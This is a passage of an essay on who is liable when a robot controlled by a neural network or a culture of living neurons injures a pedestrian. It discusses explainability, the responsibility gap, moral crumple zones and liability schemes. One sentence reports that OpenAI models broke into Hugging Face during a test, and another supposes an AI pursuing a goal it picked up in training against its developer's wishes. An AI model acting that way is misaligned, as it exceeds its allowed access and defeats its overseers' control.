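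The original culture would probably die before an expert could examine it for the trial, even if someone removed it from the robot on the day of the accident and looked after it well. Cortical Labs advertises that the CL1 keeps neurons alive for up to six months, but a claimant under the revised Product Liability Directive generally has three years to sue.

An expert therefore cannot answer counterfactual questions about the one decision that caused the harm, but can still estimate how cultures of this type usually behave. The expert could grow several by the same method, present the original and altered signals many times in random order, and compare how often each led to the harmful movement. Random order keeps gradual changes in the cells from favouring one signal. The expert might find that such cultures turn left in 40 percent of cases with one signal and 55 percent with the other. A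 regulator, or a court deciding whether the design was safe enough, could use that result, but it would not establish why this robot turned left on this occasion.

### What people wrote around the cells

In the navigation study, people wrote the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule, each short enough that an expert could explain all three in an afternoon. The CL1 also stores its recordings, according to its maker, so an investigator could see which pulses the cells received and which spikes the electrodes picked up. An expert can rerun the encoder and decoder exactly, even after the culture has died. The researchers did a similar rerun when they swapped "left" and "right" by applying a different decoder to old spikes.

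These parts can sometimes explain an accident completely. Suppose a culture had controlled the robot by the bins, using the encoder and decoder from the grid. The cells would have received one of three signals about the direction of the destination, and no information about the kneeling man. The decoder's only outputs would have been forward, left and right, so the robot could not have stopped for him, whatever connections had formed between the cells. An expert could prove this from a page of code.

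That explanation works because so little information passes through the culture. If the encoder had sent a detailed camera image and the decoder had included "stop", the expert could show that the cells had received different signals for a man and a bin, but not why they did not respond to the difference. Nobody can ask a culture for its reasons either, although people's reports of their own reasons are often wrong.

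The feedback rule shows what the makers tried to encourage, but it is poor evidence of what the cells learned. Every culture in the navigation study received feedback under the same rule, yet the performance of the worst 1 percent of configurations fell further below chance.

Some decoders are trained rather than written by hand, and a trained decoder can account for much of the performance that news reports attribute to the cells. Schottlender and colleagues first recorded how their culture responded to known digits and trained a decoder on these responses. In the best configuration, the decoder gave 91.9 percent accuracy without feedback to the cells. Feedback raised this to 95.6 percent, but accuracy was lower with feedback than without it when the digits were encoded in other ways. With four classes instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.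 In Doom, an independent researcher combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination did better than the algorithm alone. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) describes a Bristol experiment in which a software classifier identified Braille characters from the responses of balls of brain tissue, with up to 83 percent accuracy.

The expert can at least examine a trained decoder with the methods that work for software. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with physical materials, describes a common approach called reservoir computing, in which engineers leave the material as it is and train only the decoder, or readout, which is often a simple weighted sum. The expert can archive the decoder's weights, rerun it on the stored spikes and find out which electrodes had the decisive effect on the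 result. Before anyone blames or excuses the neurons, the expert should also replace their activity with random spikes and see how much worse the robot performs.

### Would a complete measurement be enough?

These difficulties may only reflect the poor instruments of 2026. An expert who could measure every cell and connection might be able to explain a culture as well as they could explain software. The fruit fly provides a partial test of this idea. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which has more than 50 million connections and about 139,000 neurons, roughly a sixth as many as a CL1.

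Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The diagram determines which neurons affect which others and how strongly. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also tested predictions by switching on particular neurons in living flies. For simple reflexes, a wiring diagram can help answer the kind of "what if" question a court asks.

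A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a neuron's response, such as how easily it fires. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined how much this matters, using artificial networks whose correct behaviour they knew. They gave a second network the same connections but different properties for its individual neurons, and trained it to reproduce the first one's activity. The connections alone often did little to determine that activity, but adding recordings from a small share of the neurons removed most of the ambiguity. This is encouraging for a controller recorded through only 60 electrodes. The approach still requires a wiring diagram, however, and to map the fly's brain, researchers cut it into about 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope.

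Killing one fly to learn about others makes sense because fly brains are wired in much the same way. But neurons scattered on a chip connect differently every time, so an investigator can learn little about one culture from a map of another. The investigator could slice up the culture that was steering the robot to map it, but could then never test it again, and the map would show the connections as they were when the culture died.

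Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording questioned whether even perfect data would lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They knew all its connections and could record each of its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and found some that only one of the games needed. Those that only Donkey Kong needed perform basic operations that are not specific to the game, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the picture, although they do not compute brightness. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes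 information.

The usual reply is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording themselves note, among other differences, that brains are far slower and do much more in parallel, so methods that fail on a chip might work better on neurons. Another reply is that neuroscientists would normally design simpler experiments than running a whole video game and watching the transistors.

Jonas and Kording's results are less discouraging for a court than for neuroscience. Removing a transistor was a misleading guide to its function, but it correctly showed whether the game would have started without it. They could test this because they had an exact copy of the chip and could start it from the same state thousands of times. A complete measurement of a culture would help an investigator most if it made such a copy possible, but nobody has yet made one of a living network.

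### What lawyers have written

Very little legal writing deals with these devices. One exception is Alžběta Krausová's 2024 article in *The Lawyer Quarterly*, *Robots with Biological Brains*, which addresses their autonomy and the liability for what they do. Zhou and colleagues name robot control as a possible long-term use of their work, but neither they nor Schottlender and colleagues discuss who would be responsible for an accident. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" but does not specify whether a machine that computes partly with living cells qualifies. No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a robot controlled by a neuronal culture.

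## Does a correct explanation settle who is responsible?

Suppose everyone accepts the experts' explanation of what the robot by the bins did. Its controller responded to the kneeling man as it responds to bins, and the robot would have stopped if he had been standing. This explanation is faithful, but it doesn't identify anyone who did something wrong.

People use "responsible" to mean several things. A person or thing causes an injury by making a difference to whether it happens. The controller caused this one, but so did the customer who ordered a parcel that evening and the man who chose that spot to tie his shoe. A person is at fault if they fall short of a standard, such as reasonable care, and answerable if they owe others an account. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition under which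 an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences. A person or company is liable if they owe money, and an insurer can owe it without having caused anything or done anything wrong.

The explanation covers only the part of the causation that involved the controller. Suppose a robotics firm trained the controller, a supermarket owns the robot, and a delivery company operates it. Each row of the table adds one invented fact to the same explanation.

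| Additional fact | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|
| The robotics firm's tests had shown the robot passing too close to a kneeling dummy, and the firm sold it anyway | The developer |
| The manual set a limit of 1 metre per second near obstacles, and the delivery company had raised it to 1.5 | The operator |
| The firm had offered a free update that fixed the problem, and the supermarket had put off installing it for two months | The owner |
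| All three had tested the robot with kneeling people, and it failed only with a rare mix of dusk, coat colour and bins that no reasonable test would have included | Nobody |

An expert could not find any of these facts in the network's weights. The explanation still helps an investigator decide where to look, since test reports about people on the ground matter much more once the investigator knows that kneeling affected the decision. Judson and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method. They write that even after an investigator has labelled a car "reckless" or "pathological", how a court should use the label is a policy question.

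### The argument for a responsibility gap

The last row of the table describes an unlucky exception. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that learning machines would make such cases common. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
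2. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns and acts autonomously cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines.
5. Some harm will therefore occur for which nobody can fairly take responsibility.

The same reasoning gives familiar results for ordinary machines. An operator is responsible for what a machine does when it behaves as its manual describes, but not when its brakes suddenly fail.

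In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument by imagining an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming its programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets. Blaming the commanding officer would be unfair if the officer could not control which target it chose. Blaming the weapon would be pointless, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow also held that fighting a war is permissible only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths, and he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

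Sparrow's argument depends on a machine being autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. The delivery robot is far less autonomous than that. It goes where people send it and passes obstacles the way it was trained to.

Matthias's second premise is also doubtful for this robot. Its weights stay fixed after sale, so its makers could have tested the same network that was controlling it when it hit the man. A correct explanation of the accident comes too late to give anyone the foresight that the first premise requires, but it can show that the accident was foreseeable. If the robot fails whenever people kneel beside bins, an afternoon of testing with a kneeling dummy would have revealed the fault. The second premise is much more plausible for a neuronal culture, because its cells keep changing and nobody can copy it.

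A common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can be responsible for choices they made before the accident, such as those Tschider lists. Choosing to send a machine that nobody can predict onto a busy pavement may itself be careless. Lima and colleagues cite Deborah Johnson's view that responsibility gaps arise only if people decide to build and deploy systems that leave them. Some philosophers go further and argue that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. This reply works well for the first three rows of the table but not for the fourth, in which everyone took reasonable care. Still, a careful driver who has a sudden stroke and hits a cyclist is not at fault either, and nobody concludes from this that cars require a new theory of responsibility.

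A person or company can also accept responsibility in advance. Some carmakers have promised to answer for accidents caused by their self-driving cars, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires a company to take on that role. The role makes someone answerable and can make them liable, but it cannot make a careful person guilty, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a death calls for blame.

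Strict liability is a third reply, but it deals only with payment. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias's gap is really four gaps: in culpability, where nobody deserves blame; in moral accountability; in public accountability; and in active responsibility, which means people's readiness to prevent harm. An explanation helps most with the two accountability gaps, because people cannot give an account of something they do not understand. Under strict liability, the man can be paid for his wrist, but the culpability gap remains and nobody has to explain anything to him.

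Matthias now thinks that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule", according to an interview in The Irish Times (2023). This is a claim about power, so an explanation of a network would not refute it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

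One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but so had the people who designed the cockpit and the training on the assumption that the autopilot would rarely fail. The Tempe crash is another case, since prosecutors charged only the woman in the driver's seat.

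Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues found a similar tendency in experiments published in 2020. They described fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

Suppose an employee of the delivery company watches 20 robots on a screen, looking at each for three seconds in turn. The robot by the bins moves at 1.5 metres per second, and the man becomes visible at 6 metres, so she has four seconds to notice him. The chance that she looks at this robot at any point in those four seconds is about 12 percent. The statement "the controller treated him as a bin, and the supervisor did not intervene" is true, but it makes her seem careless for missing something she had little chance to see.

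*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* (Artzt and deVadoss, 2026) proposes a better standard, under which human oversight counts only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop the action before it does harm. By this standard, the supervisor's employer should answer for the accident, because it gave her 20 robots to watch. An explanation offered in court should therefore include what the people around the robot could see and do, and the decision log should record any alert the robot sent them.

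The opposite mistake would be to excuse everyone who was not in control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators could then escape liability by failing to control their systems. For example, the delivery company could reduce its legal risk by dismissing its supervisor.

### Can an explanation shift the blame?

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can shift blame away from a system's designers. They discuss explanations that a system gives after its decision, mainly in medicine, hiring and finance, but their argument applies to robots too.

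They expect some of the blame to move to the machine. People often judge others by their reasons, and a machine that states reasons seems to act on them. If a robot reports "bins on the right, path clear", it may seem to have made an honest or foolish mistake, and people may overlook the engineers who trained it. People also tend to blame those who seem able to have prevented a harm, and explanations can make a system seem more capable than it is.

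Blame may also shift to the people a decision affects, especially when the explanation is a counterfactual. "The robot would have stopped if he had been standing" is a statement about the controller, but a juror could easily hear it as advice the man should have followed. He had no way of knowing that kneeling was dangerous, and he was entitled to tie his shoe. Lima and colleagues add that a company can exploit such impressions, since it usually chooses which explanation people receive.

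The argument is plausible, but the 2022 paper supports it mostly with research on related questions, such as whether people blame algorithms at all. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, 2023) tested part of it in three studies with 1,153 participants. An AI system's explainability made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. How much they blamed the machine depended most on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all.

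The result counts against the worry that explanations make people blame machines. It is weak evidence about how people would judge the man by the bins, because the studies measured blame towards machines, designers and users, not towards the injured. Participants also read short descriptions and did not hear a company's lawyer argue its case, as they might over a two-week trial.

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts relates the law to cases like Air Canada's, in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The law does not create strict liability, so defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else, including the injured man, was partly at fault.

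### Responsibility without opening the brain

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of AI often apply a double standard. When people explain a decision, they cite their beliefs and aims, and nobody demands an account of what their brain cells were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for machines.

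Lawyers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* (2026) summarises a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts attribute intent even to corporations, which have no minds. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that courts can often deal with black boxes by asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether the product's design was defective. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes adding a "malfunction doctrine" to negligence law. In product liability, such a doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody has identified the faulty part.

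Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms, and they discuss automated transport in particular. A good practical reason to agree is that judges and jurors know roughly how human drivers think. If a driver brakes for people who are standing, they can assume that he will also brake for people who are kneeling. Nobody can safely assume this about a neural controller. But replays with a kneeling and a standing man would close most of that gap in knowledge without requiring anyone to read the network's features. The double-standard argument is therefore stronger against demands to decode the network than against demands to test it.

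Victims can also be compensated without anyone explaining the AI's decision. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should face rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals cause however careful the keepers were. Negligence is harder to prove, because a claimant has to show what reasonable care in training such a model consists of, when the developers hold the evidence and cannot themselves verify that the model is safe.

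*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims quickly without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation over them. There, the man could have his wrist treated and part of his lost wages replaced without learning anything about the robot's controller.

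Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could end up harming the people it is supposed to protect. He notes that many scholars treat the opacity of AI as a reason for strict liability and assume that companies can simply insure themselves, but he says they have neglected what this insurance would cost. His objection is probably weaker for delivery robots than for AI in general, because a fleet soon produces an accident rate that an insurer can use to set a price, and a slow robot can do only limited damage.

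### What payment leaves unsettled

After the man is compensated, the companies may sue each other. Suppose the robotics firm paid him €40,000 and had bought its object detector from a supplier. The firm has a good case for recovering much of that sum if the detector never distinguished him from the bins, but almost no case if the detector detected a person and the firm's own planner didn't use that result. The explanation may therefore decide how the companies divide the loss, even though the victim didn't need it to get his money.

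A correct explanation will not always settle who is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and many companies contribute to one system. *Governing AI Agents* cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately divide the work among many parties.

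Explanations also matter when a prosecutor has to prove recklessness. Suppose the delivery company had received ten reports of robots passing too close to crouching children. If those near misses had the same cause as the collision, its managers had run the risk that led to the man's injury. If a dirty lens on one robot caused the near misses, the managers had ignored a different danger. Telling these cases apart requires an explanation of both the near misses and the collision.

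Preventing the next accident depends even more directly on a correct explanation, because engineers have to know which part of the controller to fix. Payment alone may not lead to a fix, because the company may decide to let its insurer keep paying for wrist injuries indefinitely if the payments cost less than retraining the controller.

The victim will also want to know whether he was unlucky or whether somebody had decided that a few injuries were acceptable. Judson and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a quotation from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." The victim cannot learn which it was from a cheque or from a statement about features in a network. He needs a person to explain both the robot's decision and the company's, and that person must have to listen to his reply.

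### Two ways to place responsibility without decoding the network

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, PNAS) starts from the fact that a machine-learning system needs an objective before it can learn, and that a person has to supply one. Further human choices follow, which Hilbert sorts into five layers. The table applies these layers to the robot by the bins.

| Layer | Human choice | Question about the robot |
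|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective | How did training weigh a late parcel against a near miss? |
| 1 | Training | Did the data include people on the ground? |
| 2 | Deployment | Who chose this pavement and this speed? |
| 3 | Use | Did anyone's instructions make the collision more likely? |
| 4 | Care after deployment | Who read the near-miss reports, and what did they do? |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice is attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much responsibility that party should bear. The more specifically someone intended the output, the more culpable they are. He compares this to making dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way has chosen the result, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the possible results and their odds. The robot's makers are like the maker of the fair die. They did not choose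 the collision, but they chose how to train the network that made it possible, and they had to consider the risks.

The layers make a useful checklist because nearly every question in the table concerns documents and decisions that a court can examine in the usual way. But Hilbert makes too much of the claim that the chain of human intentions is never broken. A kitchen knife also exists because people made deliberate choices. An unbroken chain guarantees that there is somebody to question, but it doesn't show that anyone was at fault. Hilbert does require foreseeability before he assigns culpability, but culpability then depends much more on foreseeability than on intention.

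His scheme also needs an explanation of the network more often than it first appears. A court still has to decide whether the missing images of kneeling people caused the collision, and Hilbert acknowledges that opacity makes such links hard to prove. He proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for foreseeable kinds of harm, similar to those in the EU's new product liability rules. For harm with many contributors, he suggests borrowing from other schemes, such as the American vaccine fund, which makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. He gives no formula for dividing responsibility among the layers, and two experts could easily assign very different shares. Hilbert discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

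Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a much simpler approach. As Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), they classify AI systems as the law has long classified dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether somebody controls them. An airline's chatbot that promises a discount by mistake is a Pomeranian, because it isn't very dangerous and has an obvious owner. Military AI is a pit bull, which is dangerous but also has an owner. A system that nobody controls is a fox if it spreads rumours and a wolf if it empties people's accounts.

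Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* puts self-driving cars in the same category as pit bulls, and their manufacturers can be liable. The small delivery robot belongs in that category too. The man would need to know only whose robot it was, not what its network computed. The Harvard team would require AI systems to carry a digital "collar" that identifies the owner and lists what the system may do. A bank's website could block any system without one.

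The dog analogy is weakest when a robot's owner and manufacturer share control of it, which is also where Hilbert's layers are most useful. A dog usually has one owner, and its breeder cannot change its behaviour overnight with an update, as a robot's manufacturer often can. A supermarket that owns a robot may therefore have less control over it than the firm that sold it. Sending every victim to the owner would be quick, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the cost. The two proposals could work together, with the collar identifying who pays first and the layers helping to decide who pays in the end.

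Weinstock worries most about wolves, including systems that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. A delivery robot is harder to lose track of than a program because it occupies space and needs charging. But if its owner goes bankrupt, compulsory insurance would help the man more than a collar, which would lead him to a company with no money.

### Should the robot itself be responsible?

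In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the EU has not created such a status.

A robot owns nothing, so it could pay the man only if somebody gave it money or insurance. An insurer can pay him without the robot being a legal person, and personhood could even leave him worse off. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued Carlton, who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that the complaint did not justify making Carlton pay personally. If robots were legal persons, a manufacturer could similarly divide liability among a thousand of them, each with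 minimal insurance.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses the less drastic option of imposing duties on AI systems without making them persons, because AI systems currently have no legal duties to follow. Weil points out that if an AI system had a duty not to injure people, its developer could be liable for its misconduct, just as a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door. The nightclub is not liable if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival, and a developer might similarly escape liability if the system was pursuing a goal that it had picked up in training against the developer's wishes. A court would then have to find out which goal the system was pursuing, so an explanation of its decisions would matter more than it does now.

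Weinstock is more open to treating ownerless AI systems somewhat like corporations, so that people can sue them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes this fictional personhood from a legal identity like a human being's. Neither would help the man with the broken wrist much, because he can already sue three companies.
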